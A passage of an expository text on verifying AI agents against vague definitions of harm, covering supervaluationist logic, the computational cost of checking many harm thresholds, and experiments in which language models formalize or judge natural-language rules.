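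Williams prefers global consequence and denies that it threatens classical reasoning. He argues that "determinately" may not be a logical word like "and", whose meaning must stay fixed in logic. If its meaning may vary, D*h* no longer follows from *h*, and the counterexamples disappear. Incurvati and Schlöder mention Nicholas Jones's objection that supervaluationists could then no longer study patterns of argument special to vague language, such as the step from *h* to D*h*.

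### A proof system with three kinds of statement

Incurvati and Schlöder accept that the unrestricted rules fail and work out exactly when they are safe. Their proof system is "multilateral", which means that it marks each sentence as asserted, rejected or weakly asserted. To reject a sentence is to refrain from believing it, and to weakly assert it is to refrain from disbelieving it. The marks fit the three verdicts well. For the sentence "the agent is harmless":

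| Mark | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|
| Asserted | verified |
| Rejected | not verified |
| Weakly asserted | not refuted |

An agent is indeterminate if we should both reject and weakly assert that it is harmless.

The system allows the step from asserting *A* to asserting D*A*. It also has versions of all four rules, but the part of a proof that starts from a supposition may not use the rules that introduce D. The restricted reductio shows why this restriction is enough. Suppose that *h*, "the loss is harmful", leads to a contradiction by ordinary steps. If we rejected "the loss is not harmful", we would have to weakly assert *h*, which means that the loss is harmful under at least one definition. The ordinary steps all work under that definition, so they produce the contradiction there. We must therefore assert that the loss is not harmful. The argument would fail if the proof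 used a step from *h* to D*h*, because being harmful under one definition isn't enough to support D*h*.

Incurvati and Schlöder prove that the assertions derivable in their system are exactly the global consequences. *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* reaches a similar result by a different method, using proofs that are classical in form except for one step.

Williamson's later paper argues that such restrictions are too demanding for people, who would have to keep track of which of their arguments are good enough to use inside a supposition. Mathematicians never seem to do this. The objection has some force for human reasoning but much less for proof-checking software, which can record every use of a rule and automatically reject the forbidden ones.

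### When a certificate becomes a premise

Verifiers rely heavily on reductio, typically by assuming that some run is harmful at some threshold *t* and deriving a contradiction. The assumption and every later step concern the same threshold, so the proof uses only local consequence. All four rules therefore remain valid, and most of the dispute does not affect a verifier that works this way.

Leaving the word "determinately" out of the specification isn't quite enough, however. Williamson develops an argument by Delia Graff Fara that the rules can fail without it, once we allow inferences that depend on background facts. Her example is about tallness, but it works for harm too. Suppose we know that the thresholds run from 50 to 200 euros, and consider this argument:

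1. Loss X is harmful.
2. Loss Y is not harmful.
3. Therefore X is more than one cent larger than Y.

When the threshold *t* for a harmful loss ranges from 50 to 200 euros, the argument "loss X is harmful and loss Y is not, so X is more than one cent larger than Y" is valid. If both premises are true under every threshold, X is at least 200 euros and Y is below 50, so the conclusion is true. Contraposition would turn this into the sorites step "X is harmful and at most one cent larger than Y, so Y is harmful", which fails when X is 200 euros and Y is 199.99. A verifier that considers one threshold at a time would reject the original argument, because at *t* = 100 a loss of 100 euros is harmful and a loss of 99.99 is not, although they differ by only one cent.

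The same mistake is easier to make with certificates. Suppose the payment module can lose 30 euros if the user's card has a payment limit and 120 euros if it doesn't, and the subscription module can lose 10 euros more than the payment module in each case. If the payment module is verified, the card must have a limit, so the subscription module can lose at most 40 euros and is verified too. An engineer might wrongly record this in her library of lemmas as "if the payment module is harmless, so is the subscription module".

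That lemma is false. If the card has no limit and *t* = 125, the payment module's loss of 120 euros is harmless, but the subscription module's loss of 130 euros is harmful. Keefe's version of conditional proof gives the correct lemma: if the payment module is *determinately* harmless, the subscription module is harmless. To use it, the engineer needs a certificate for the payment module that covers every admissible threshold, not just one.

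## The computational cost of checking every definition

Producing a certificate that covers 15,001 thresholds need not take 15,001 times as long as producing one that covers a single threshold. The time depends mostly on how the definitions are related and on whether the engineer is trying to verify a system or refute it.

### Searching for a definition and a run together

A system fails to be verified if one run is harmful under one admissible definition:

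∃*p* ∈ *P* ∃*r* ∈ *R* : *H*(*p*, *r*)

Both quantifiers are existential, so the verifier can look for the definition and the run in a single search. The engineer adds the threshold *t* to the model as a variable, allows any starting value from 50 to 200 euros, and keeps that value fixed throughout the run. An ordinary model checker then looks for a run in which the loss is at least *t*. Any counterexample includes the value of *t* at which the run is harmful, and if there is none, the system is verified.

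Refutation needs a harmful run for every definition, ∀*p* ∃*r* *H*(*p*, *r*), so a single failing pair of definition and run isn't enough. This alternation of quantifiers usually makes the problem harder. If runs have a bounded length and a computer can quickly test whether a given run is harmful under a given definition, then searching for a failing pair is a problem in the class NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Showing that a system is *not* refuted requires a definition under which it passes, and checking that definition means ruling out every possible harmful run. Refutation therefore belongs to a class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists believe that the higher level contains harder problems, though nobody has proved it.

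The verifier can often avoid checking every definition. It picks any admissible definition and looks for a run that is harmful under it. If it finds one, it rules out every definition under which that run is harmful, then repeats the search with one of the remaining definitions. The system is refuted if no definitions remain, but not if the verifier reaches a definition with no harmful run. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method for generating programs automatically, uses a similar loop.

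For the purchasing agent with a worst loss of 120 euros, the verifier might start at *t* = 50 and find the run that loses 120, which crosses out 7,001 thresholds. It might then try *t* = 150 and find no harmful run. These two checks are enough to show that the agent is indeterminate. If the loop instead ends in a refutation, the collected runs include a harmful one for each definition, which an auditor needs to see.

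### From 30,000 checks to three

A more realistic definition of harm would have several numerical parameters. For example, a loss might count as harmful only if it reaches all of these minimums:

- an amount in euros
- a share of the user's monthly income
- a number of days before she gets the money back
- a number of hours she spends sorting it out.

With ten candidate values for each of the four minimums, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. Suppose there are also three accounts of how the loss must be connected to the agent: the causal definition, the basic counterfactual one, and the counterfactual one with a path blocked. That makes 30,000 definitions. Checking them all at one minute each would take nearly 21 days.

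Most of these checks are unnecessary because harm is monotone in each parameter, meaning that lowering a minimum can add harmful runs but never remove any. Write *p* ≤ *p′* if both definitions use the same account of the connection and each minimum in *p* is no higher than the corresponding one in *p′*. Then

p ≤ p′ → (H(p′, r) → H(p, r))

Let *p*₀ be the strictest combination, where all four minimums take their lowest values. Any run that is harmful under some combination is also harmful under *p*₀, so if no run is harmful under *p*₀, none is harmful under the other 9,999 combinations. One check for each account therefore replaces 10,000, which reduces the total from 30,000 checks to three.

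Refutation likewise needs checks only at the opposite corner, where all four minimums are at their highest, because a system that fails there fails under every combination. Three more checks therefore show whether the system is refuted, and six in total are enough for the complete verdict.

This shortcut works only if the strictest corner is admissible, and it may not be. The four lowest values together might count a loss of 50 euros as harmful even though the user got it back the next day after a short phone call. If everyone agrees that such a loss is harmless, the corner is inadmissible, even though each of its values is reasonable in some other combination.

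Suppose the values of each parameter are numbered from 0 (strictest) to 9 (most lenient), and a definition is admissible only if its four numbers add up to at least 18. Exactly 670 combinations add up to 18, and none of them is stricter than another. Every other admissible combination is more lenient than at least one of these, so the verifier needs 670 checks per account, or 2,010 in all, which take about a day and a half at one minute each. This is the worst case for parameters of this size, because any larger set of the 10⁴ combinations would include one that is stricter than another.

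Checking the inadmissible corner first is still worthwhile. If the system passes there, it also passes under every admissible definition, and the engineer can stop. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the runs that count as harmful at that corner may not count as harmful under any admissible definition.

### Properties that are not monotone

Monotonicity of harm doesn't guarantee that the property to be proved is monotone. Suppose two people share an account, and the specification forbids the agent to harm only one of them. In one run, the first person loses 80 euros and the second loses 120. At *t* = 50 both are harmed, and at *t* = 200 neither is, so the agent passes at both ends of the range. But at *t* = 100 only the second person is harmed, so the agent violates the specification. It fails at 4,000 thresholds, from 80.01 to 120 euros, and an engineer who checked only the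 ends of the range would miss all of them.

A violation requires one loss to be harmful and another not to be, so raising the threshold can create a violation as well as remove one. A search that treats *t* as a variable still finds the violation directly. Alternatively, the verifier can group the thresholds that classify the two losses in the same way. This gives three groups: thresholds up to 80 euros, those from 80.01 to 120, and those above 120. If these are the only losses in the model, three checks cover the whole range.

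### When one definition is the strictest

The purchasing agent is verified for the simple property that no run is harmful exactly when it passes at 50 euros. Checking the other 15,000 thresholds therefore seems unnecessary, since an engineer could define a harmful run as one that loses at least 50 euros and prove that no such run occurs.

The proof would be the same, but the set gives a reason for choosing 50, which is that people judged it the lowest threshold faithful to the word. Others can challenge that judgement with a clear case on either side. The set also separates agents that the strictest definition treats the same. Agents with worst losses of 60 and 250 euros both fail at 50 euros, but the first is indeterminate and the second is refuted. If people later agree that losses below 80 euros are harmless, the first agent becomes verified without a new proof, as long as someone recorded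 which thresholds it passed.

Even when no definition in the set is the strictest, an engineer can always construct one:

H\*(r) = ∃p ∈ P : H(p, r)

The predicate *H*\* counts a run as harmful if at least one admissible definition does, so a system is verified exactly when none of its runs satisfies *H*\*. But *H*\* may not be an admissible definition itself. If the admissible definitions include a causal and a counterfactual one, *H*\* can count both a pre-empted payment and a fully refunded one as harmful, although neither definition counts both. Presenting *H*\* as the meaning of "harmful" would therefore be a mistake, because it is a device for running the check.

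Refutation has no equivalent device. The obvious candidate, "harmful under every definition", fails for systems that violate different definitions in different runs.

### Why the optimistic and pessimistic checks can be wrong

Strong Kleene evaluation needs at most two ordinary checks, however many definitions there are. Bruns and Godefroid show that preparing the two models takes time proportional to the size of the original, so the method takes about as much computation as ordinary model checking. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) extends the same kind of reduction to strategy logic, which can express what a group of agents can bring about.

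The method takes little computation because it doesn't check that its two models correspond to real definitions. It first removes negation from the formula by pairing each statement, such as "this loss is harmful", with a separate statement, "this loss is not harmful", that has the opposite value. If the first is unknown, so is the second. The optimistic check then makes every unknown statement true, so if it is unknown whether a loss of 120 euros is harmful, the loss becomes both harmful and not harmful. The pessimistic check makes both statements false. Neither result matches a precisification, which would make exactly one of the two statements true.

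The method misses the violation by the agent that loses 120 euros and provides neither a refund nor a notice. Harmful losses require a refund and all others require a notice, so the agent breaks a rule under every definition of harm. But the optimistic check treats the loss as not harmful when it evaluates the refund rule, and as harmful when it evaluates the notice rule. The agent passes both rules, so the method can't return "false".

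Suppose an engineer pushes all negations in a formula inward to the basic statements, and each statement then occurs only with negation or only without it. Godefroid and Huth (2005) show in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking* that the faster method is as precise for such formulas as thorough semantics, which considers every way of filling in the unknowns. Many common requirements have this form, including "this never happens" and "every request eventually gets a response". A program can check whether a formula has this form in time proportional to its length. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the faster method also correctly handles "*A* if and only if *B*", which uses both statements with and without negation.

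This guarantee is weaker for vague words, because thorough semantics may not account for penumbral constraints. In "every loss is either not seriously harmful or harmful", no term occurs both negated and unnegated, so the formula passes the test. But for a loss of 175 euros, both methods return "unknown", although the sentence is true under every admissible precisification.

### The price of an exact answer

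Bruns and Godefroid also worked out the computational complexity of thorough semantics for several logics. The underlying problem is to decide whether an incomplete model has any completion that satisfies a formula. The table compares its complexity with that of checking a complete model. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes what can or must happen from each state, and linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs.

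| Logic | Ordinary check | Is there a completion that satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | linear time | NP-complete |
| CTL | time proportional to model size × formula length | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the input size, *n*. EXPTIME allows time up to 2 to the power of a polynomial in *n*, such as 2ⁿ, and 2EXPTIME allows such an exponential in the exponent, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. At *n* = 5, 2ⁿ is 32, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion. Increasing *n* by one doubles the first number and squares the second. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

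The LTL result corrects an earlier one by Bruns and Godefroid, which put the problem in EXPTIME. In *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof. The original construction translated the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next steps for the same input. The automaton may have to take one of these steps before the system's behaviour branches, and there may be no single step that suits every branch. The construction could therefore miss a completion that satisfies the formula. The corrected proof uses a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible next step for each input. Its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

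Godefroid and Piterman showed that no method can be much faster by using a problem already known to be 2EXPTIME-hard, that of deciding whether some program can respond to every possible sequence of inputs so that an LTL formula always holds. They built a model in which the inputs are known and the program's outputs are unknown. A completion fills in an output for each history of inputs, so it amounts to a strategy for the program, and finding a completion is as hard as finding the strategy.

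This proof also suggests why verification against a set of harm definitions need not take so much computation. A completion's values can be set separately for each history, whereas a precisification must classify the same relevant facts the same way every time. Once the verifier fixes a precisification, every statement about harm has a definite value and an ordinary LTL check is enough. The verifier can check the definitions one at a time, reusing the same memory, so deciding "verified" and deciding "refuted" both remain in PSPACE as long as each definition has a reasonably short description. This follows from the definitions and standard facts about PSPACE, but it limits only memory, and the time can still grow with the number of definitions.

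In thorough semantics, as in supervaluationist verification, some verdicts take more computation than others. Godefroid and Piterman explain that one ordinary LTL check can establish that *all* completions satisfy a formula. The verifier builds a model that allows every possible choice of the missing values as it runs, then looks for a violation. Only a violation makes the second step necessary, which is to check whether any completion satisfies the formula and takes more computation. An engineer who only wants to know whether a system is verified can skip that step.

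The computation time also depends on the kind of property. "No loss is ever harmful" is a safety property, which means that any violation occurs within finitely many steps and cannot be undone later. Godefroid and Piterman show that the time for the time-consuming step grows only linearly with the size of the model for safety properties, but quadratically for "every harmful loss is eventually refunded", a response property. This difference matters in practice because models are usually large, while specifications are usually short.

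Some methods fall between the fast check and the exact one. Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms*, define an evaluation that still works part by part but gives more definite answers than the standard one. They implemented it for models that record only selected facts about a program, and report encouraging preliminary experiments.

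### Rewriting the specification

Another approach is to keep the cheap method and change the formula. Write *h* for "the loss is harmful", *R* for "the agent gives a refund" and *N* for "the agent sends a notice". The rule about refunds and notices is

(¬h ∨ R) ∧ (h ∨ N)

If *h* is unknown and the agent does neither, both halves are unknown, and so is the whole. Now add a third part:

(¬h ∨ R) ∧ (h ∨ N) ∧ (R ∨ N)

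The addition doesn't change the truth value under any precisification, since the first two parts already imply that the agent must do one or the other. But Strong Kleene evaluation now returns "false" when the agent does neither, because *R* ∨ *N* is false whatever the value of *h*.

Logicians call this semantic minimization. *Semantic Minimization of 3-Valued Propositional Formulae* (Reps, Loginov and Sagiv, 2002) gives an algorithm that finds a best possible replacement for any propositional formula. The replacement can be much longer than the original, and Godefroid and Huth point out that finding it is NP-hard. They also prove that some formulas of CTL and LTL have no best replacement in the same logic, although one always exists in the more expressive modal mu-calculus.

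Nejati and colleagues turn this into a three-step procedure. It first runs the quick check and stops if the answer is definite. If the answer is "maybe", it tests whether the formula is already in its best form, in which case "maybe" is correct. Otherwise, it rewrites the formula and runs the quick check again. In their example of the program with an unknown *t*, the rewritten formula requires *x* and *y* to stay odd until something impossible happens, and the quick check returns "false". The rewriting can make the formula exponentially longer.

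Because the best replacement doesn't depend on the model, a company could rewrite its harm specification once and use the result for every agent it checks. But the rewriting still treats the unknown statements as independent, so the engineer would have to add any penumbral constraints to the formula separately.

### Asking a theorem prover

A theorem prover can take the constraints into account from the start. The procedure in *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions* translates the whole set of possible memory states into one formula, γ, which includes the rules that every real state satisfies. To evaluate a statement φ, the procedure uses the prover to check whether γ → φ is valid and, if that fails, whether γ → ¬φ is. If both checks fail, it returns 1/2, meaning "unknown".

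For harm, γ would describe the admissible thresholds and the system, and φ would be the claim that no run is harmful. The first call checks whether the system is verified. The second checks whether, under every admissible definition, at least one run is harmful, so it contains the alternation of quantifiers that makes refutation hard.

The prover may never finish, because no algorithm can decide validity for every formula of first-order logic. A time limit solves this, but the procedure then returns 1/2 both when the definitions disagree and when the prover runs out of time. The prover's logic can also cause a wrong 1/2. In one experiment, the prover SPASS failed to show that every linked list has a last element, because its logic allowed infinitely long lists, which no computer memory could contain. A harm verifier should therefore report "indeterminate" only when it has found one definition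 under which the system passes and another under which it fails.

More restricted logics guarantee an answer, but computing it sometimes takes extremely long. One that the heap researchers considered, WS2S, has a decision procedure whose running time no fixed tower of exponentials can bound. Euro thresholds are much easier to handle than linked lists. If runs have a bounded length, the constraints on losses and thresholds can often be written as linear inequalities between whole numbers, which algorithms can always decide.

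### Finding the threshold at which the verdict changes

A verifier can calculate the threshold at which the result changes instead of testing many thresholds. If it establishes that the agent's worst loss is 120 euros, that figure determines the result for every threshold, and people can later revise the range of thresholds without running the verifier again.

Alur, Etessami and colleagues develop this idea for time limits in *Parametric Temporal Logic for Model Measuring*. Their logic can express "a request is followed in at most *x* steps by a response", with *x* left open. They give algorithms that find the values of *x* for which the property holds, including the smallest, in polynomial space, the same bound as for an ordinary LTL check. They also show that several natural extensions of the logic make the problem undecidable.

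This method would suit a rule that the agent must refund harmful losses promptly. Suppose each step of the model is one day and the admissible readings of "promptly" range from 2 to 10 days. If the smallest *x* for which the rule holds is 6, the agent satisfies the readings from 6 to 10 days and fails the stricter ones. The method applies less directly to the size of losses, because its parameters count steps rather than euros.

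With several parameters, the result is a boundary between passing and failing combinations, which can be much more complicated than a single number. For a related logic, Emerson and Trefler's *Parametric Quantitative Temporal Reasoning* (1999) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of parameters. The guarantee doesn't cover specifications in which the number of parameters keeps growing.

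### Borrowing from software product lines

Companies that sell many variants of one program face a similar problem. A car maker's software might have optional features that combine into thousands of products, most of which share nearly all their code. A featured transition system represents all these products in one model and labels each step with the products that include it. The verifier explores shared behaviour once and records which products violate the property.

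*Long-Term Average Cost in Featured Transition Systems* (2016) reports that checking products jointly against LTL properties was 2 to 38 times faster than checking each product separately. For CTL, a method that also represented the states symbolically was faster by several orders of magnitude.

A harm verifier could treat each definition as a product in a product line. When it reached a loss of 120 euros, it would label the loss "harmful if *t* ≤ 120" and continue. At the end, it would combine the labels to find all the thresholds at which the agent fails. Definitions should be easier to combine than products, because changing the definition affects only how the agent's behaviour is classified. A large speed-up is therefore plausible, but the published speed-ups come from product lines and may not carry over to harm definitions.

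If there are too many variants even for joint checking, the verifier can merge some of them. *Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems* (2018) combines an approximation that includes too much behaviour with one that includes too little, to handle properties about both what must happen and what can happen. The predicate *H*\* is a simple approximation of the first kind, since it merges all the definitions by counting a run as harmful if it is harmful under any of them. *CTL\* Model Checking on Infinite Families of Finite-State Labeled Transition Systems* (2026) addresses families with infinitely many members, which would matter if thresholds could be any real number rather than whole cents.

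### When the system contains a neural network

All these methods require the verifier to analyse the system under at least one definition. For an agent controlled by a neural network, this analysis is often the harder part. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Each unit has two modes, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. They tested their verifier on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 ReLU units each.

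Newer verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, calculate bounds on the network's outputs and split the problem into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose, which lets them avoid trying every combination. They typically prove narrow properties, for example that no small change to a particular image alters the label a network gives it. An agent's harmlessness over a long series of purchases is a much broader property, and reducing 30,000 definitions to three doesn't make harmlessness easier to prove under any one definition.

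Output bounds also show which part of the cost comes from the network. Suppose the verifier proves that the agent never loses more than 130 euros, and the largest loss it finds is 40 euros. The agent passes at every threshold above 130, but its status at thresholds from 50 to 130 is unknown. A tighter analysis of the network might bring the bound below 50 and verify the agent. If the verifier instead finds a run that loses 120 euros, the agent is already known to be indeterminate. Further analysis of the network could then settle only the thresholds between 120 and 130, and would not change the overall verdict.

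Comparing one output bound with 15,001 thresholds takes almost no time, but some definitions of harm each take a lot of computation to check. For a counterfactual definition, the verifier may have to analyse two copies of the network together, one for what the agent did and one for the default action. The causal definition lets the verifier hold any subset of the other variables fixed. With 20 other variables, there are 1,048,576 subsets, and in the worst case the verifier has to consider all of them to classify a single run.

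## Experiments with several formal readings of one rule

Before a verifier can check a definition of harm, someone has to write it in a formal language. Language models now do much of this translation, called autoformalization, and they often turn one sentence into formulas with different meanings. Several research groups deliberately generate more than one reading of a rule and compare them. None of them set out to collect the admissible definitions of "harmful", but their results help predict what would happen if an engineer tried.

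### Five judges and 56 rules

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a language model using a written list of principles. A model criticizes and compares possible replies against one principle at a time, so the outcome depends on how it interprets that principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model applying the rule "minimize harm" could count only physical harm in one case and include emotional harm in the next.

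Five openly available language models judged whether chatbot replies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the 1,000 conversations sampled. The judges disagreed in 94 percent of conversations about the rule that a reply must clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, but in only 24 percent about a rule against torture, slavery and cruelty. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with discrimination, so the judges may have disagreed about whether a reply that never mentions equality breaks the equality rule.

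The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give answer *y*, the entropy for one conversation is

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

This is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two.

### Reasonable interpreters

He and colleagues use the judges to approximate a set of "reasonable interpreters". An interpretation is reasonable if it meets three criteria:

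- **Relevance:** it relies on the text of the rules.
- **Groundedness:** there is a legal or practical reason for applying the rules in that way.
- **Consistency:** the reasoning behind a judgment is coherent and free of contradictions.

These criteria are weaker than the conditions on a precisification. None of them explicitly requires an interpreter to get the clear cases right. The third concerns the reasoning behind a judgment, not whether judgments on different cases are consistent. An interpreter could give a coherent reason for calling a loss of 100 euros harmful in one conversation and another for calling a loss of 150 euros harmless in the next, though no single threshold allows both judgments.

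To vary the readings in a controlled way, the researchers wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on the principles of legal interpretation in *Reading Law*, a book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner.

| Strategy | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Narrow | Apply the words as written, without guessing at their purpose |
| Broad | Serve the purpose of the rule, even against its literal wording |
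| Ordinary Meaning | Use everyday meanings unless the context is technical |
| Omitted Case | Don't extend the rule to cases it neither states nor implies |
| General Terms | Apply general words broadly |
| Negative Implication | Treat a list as complete |
| Grammar-Based | Follow the grammar of the sentence |
| Whole Principle | Read the rule as a whole |
| Consistent Usage | Give a repeated word the same meaning throughout |
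| Surplus Meaning | Assume that every word adds something |
| Harmonization | Make the parts of the rule compatible |
| Specific over General | Let a specific instruction override a general one |

Consistent Usage resembles the requirement that a definition of harm stay fixed during a run. The strategies mostly affect which kinds of case a rule covers, such as whether "harm" includes damage to someone's reputation. None of them settles how large a loss must be to count as harmful. Two judges could both follow the Narrow strategy while one uses a threshold of 50 euros and the other uses 200.

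The researchers then told all five judges to use the same strategy on the five rules that had divided them most, this time on 5,000 conversations. This usually reduced disagreement. For the equality rule, average entropy fell from 0.81 with no strategy to 0.55 with Negative Implication. For a rule about showing flexibility and preferring human control, entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.43 with Negative Implication but rose to 0.67 with Omitted Case.

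Even with the best strategy for each rule, the average entropy was between 0.40 and 0.57. Since a conversation's entropy can't exceed 0.97, the judges must still have disagreed in at least 40 percent of conversations. Some of this disagreement may come from vagueness that the strategies don't address, and some from models not following the strategy properly, which the researchers also mention as a limitation.

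A second experiment used all 12 strategies with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B. The equality rule, on which the five models had disagreed most, now produced the least disagreement of all 56 rules. The rule would therefore seem almost unambiguous to an engineer who varied only the strategy, but the most ambiguous of the 56 to one who used a panel of models.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

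Another way to reduce disagreement is to change the rule. He and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite rules, rewarding it when the 12 strategies led to the same judgment and when the new text stayed close to the old. For the rule that a reply must "minimize long-term risks for humanity", changing the wording to "prioritize actions that reduce" those risks lowered average entropy from 0.337 to 0.016.

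Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when the rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture was changed to say that it must not "promote or condone" torture. The new rule is easier to apply because a reply about cooking plainly complies with it. It also seems to demand less, since a neutral description of torture might comply with it but violate the original rule. Even so, most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

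A simpler method, which prompted the model for revisions without training it, sometimes failed badly. For example, it turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that the reply include an original song or rhyme promoting positive behaviour. Readers may well agree on whether a reply contains a song, but a song has little to do with risks to humanity. A rewritten definition of harm could fail in the same way.

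### Translations that must all match

The judges in these experiments gave verdicts on individual cases. Other systems produce formulas, which a solver can compare across every possible case at once. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon Web Services system of this kind that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy.

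Language models first translate the policy into one set of logical rules, which human experts can correct. When the chatbot gives an answer, several language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetical formulas can be true together, then compares the translations. Each translation's confidence score is the share of translations that imply it. The default setting uses an answer only if the score is three out of three.

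In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues define several results, two of which could be mistaken for an indeterminate verdict. "Translation ambiguous" means the confidence score is too low. The user then sees two translations and a situation that is possible under one but not the other. "Satisfiable" means the answer is consistent with the policy but doesn't follow from it.

Their example of a satisfiable answer concerns a senior citizen with 35.40 dollars who wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot says that this is not enough. That is correct if she pays without credits, because the price with the ordinary senior discount is 35.75 dollars including tax. It is wrong if she uses the credits that the park sells for 60 cents each, which each count as one dollar towards admission. Using them lowers her discount but brings the total cost to about 35.34 dollars.

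This result depends on a missing fact, as with the purchasing agent whose card may or may not have a payment limit. "Translation ambiguous" is closer to an indeterminate verdict, since a vague word could cause the translations to differ, but so could a mistake by one of the language models.

An and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark called ConditionalQA-logic. It approved 179 answers as valid, 169 of them correctly. They define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among *all* decisions:

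1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%

A system that never approved anything would score 100 percent on this measure. Of the answers the Amazon system approved, 5.6 percent were wrong, and it recognized only 14.9 percent of the valid answers. With a single translation instead of three, it made 27 wrong approvals and recognized 28 percent of the valid answers, so requiring agreement between translations prevented errors but also blocked many correct approvals. The scoring counts "invalid", "satisfiable" and "translation ambiguous" together as "not valid", so readers can't tell from these totals how many answers the system left undecided.

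Amazon's public description is less precise. *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors, says the product "can verify accuracy by up to 99%".

The system compares translations of the chatbot's answer but uses only one formal version of the policy. If the policy contains the word "harmful", the experts and the language models have settled on a definition before the comparison starts. Checking a set of definitions would also require several formal versions of the policy.

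The solver should compare the formulas themselves, not just the verdicts they produce. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing a "greater than" sign changes a formula's meaning but leaves the solver's verdict at "satisfiable". Similarly, a solver would return "satisfiable" for both a loss above 100 euros and a loss below 100 euros, because it can find a value that meets each condition, even though the conditions are opposites.

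### Finding the exact case that divides two readings

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, apply a similar comparison to the requirements themselves. They had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times each, using a setting that encourages varied output. A solver then checked every pair of a requirement's translations, in both directions, for a machine state that one allowed and the other ruled out. The system flagged a requirement as sensitive to ambiguity if any two of its translations differed, and it flagged 12 of the 64.

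Two of these concern air in the blood line. The permitted volume of air is 0.2 millilitres for a flow of "0 to 200" millilitres per minute and 0.3 for a flow of "200 to 400". The translations differed on a flow of exactly 200, and the solver returned that value as an example. The language model then used the example to rewrite the requirements so that 200 belonged to the lower range. After similar rewriting, all five translations matched for every requirement.

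As with the rewritten rules about torture and long-term risks, agreement between translations doesn't guarantee that they preserve the original meaning. One original requirement was that a pump deliver anticoagulant at "the set rate or set volume", but the clarified version includes only the set rate. A user reviews each final text and could restore the missing option, but the solver can't detect the omission because it compares the new translations only with one another.

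For a vague word, rewriting the rule until only one threshold is left would also hide borderline cases, which a supervaluationist wants to keep. For example, if two translations of "harmful" use thresholds of 100 and 150 euros, a solver could return a loss of 120 euros as a useful example of a case that they classify differently.

### Combining several formulas into one

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for translating rules into temporal logic that also ends with a single formula. The system generates four candidates by using two language models at two settings each, one for stable output and one for varied output. It then searches for runs that one candidate allows and another forbids. A language model judges whether each run fits the original text, and the first two models revise their formulas accordingly.

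The process can stop before all the candidate formulas agree, as long as at least three require few corrections and the one closest to the others nearly matches at least one of them. The system then returns that closest formula.

The researchers tried this on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words each. At first, the four candidates were equivalent for 25 percent of the sections, compared with about 87 percent for a benchmark of short instructions to robots. After revision, the process converged for 107 sections, and one of the resulting formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human reviewers looked at one short run that broke the formula, and they judged that 89 of these runs also broke the law. A correct translation must pass this check, but passing doesn't prove that a translation is correct, since a formula can be right about one violation and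 wrong about others.

Saha and colleagues also show that ambiguity can look like translation error. One benchmark contains the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. The instruction doesn't make clear whether the robot may visit AP2 before AP1. The benchmark accepts only the formula that permits this, so a system that chooses the stricter reading is marked wrong. When the researchers removed 60 such items from two benchmarks, NeuroSTAR's accuracy rose from 87.8 to 96.4 percent on one and from 75.8 to 100 percent on the other. Removing them is sensible when testing a translator, but someone verifying the robot would need to know whether it obeys both readings.

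### When one matching reading is enough

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, take the opposite approach to systems that require every translation to match. Their program receives an English sentence and a formula that a language model proposes as its translation. It derives possible readings of the sentence from a hand-written grammar of English, without using a language model for this step, and a solver compares the formula with each reading. If *M*(*N*) is the set of admissible interpretations of sentence *N*, and φ is the proposed formula, the test is

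∃*I* ∈ *M*(*N*) : φ ≡ *I*

The program returns one of four verdicts. It certifies the formula if it is equivalent to at least one reading. It rejects the formula as not derivable only if a complete search finds no match among the readings the program can handle. If the search is incomplete or the solver can't decide, the program abstains. If the formula is malformed, the program reports an invalid candidate.

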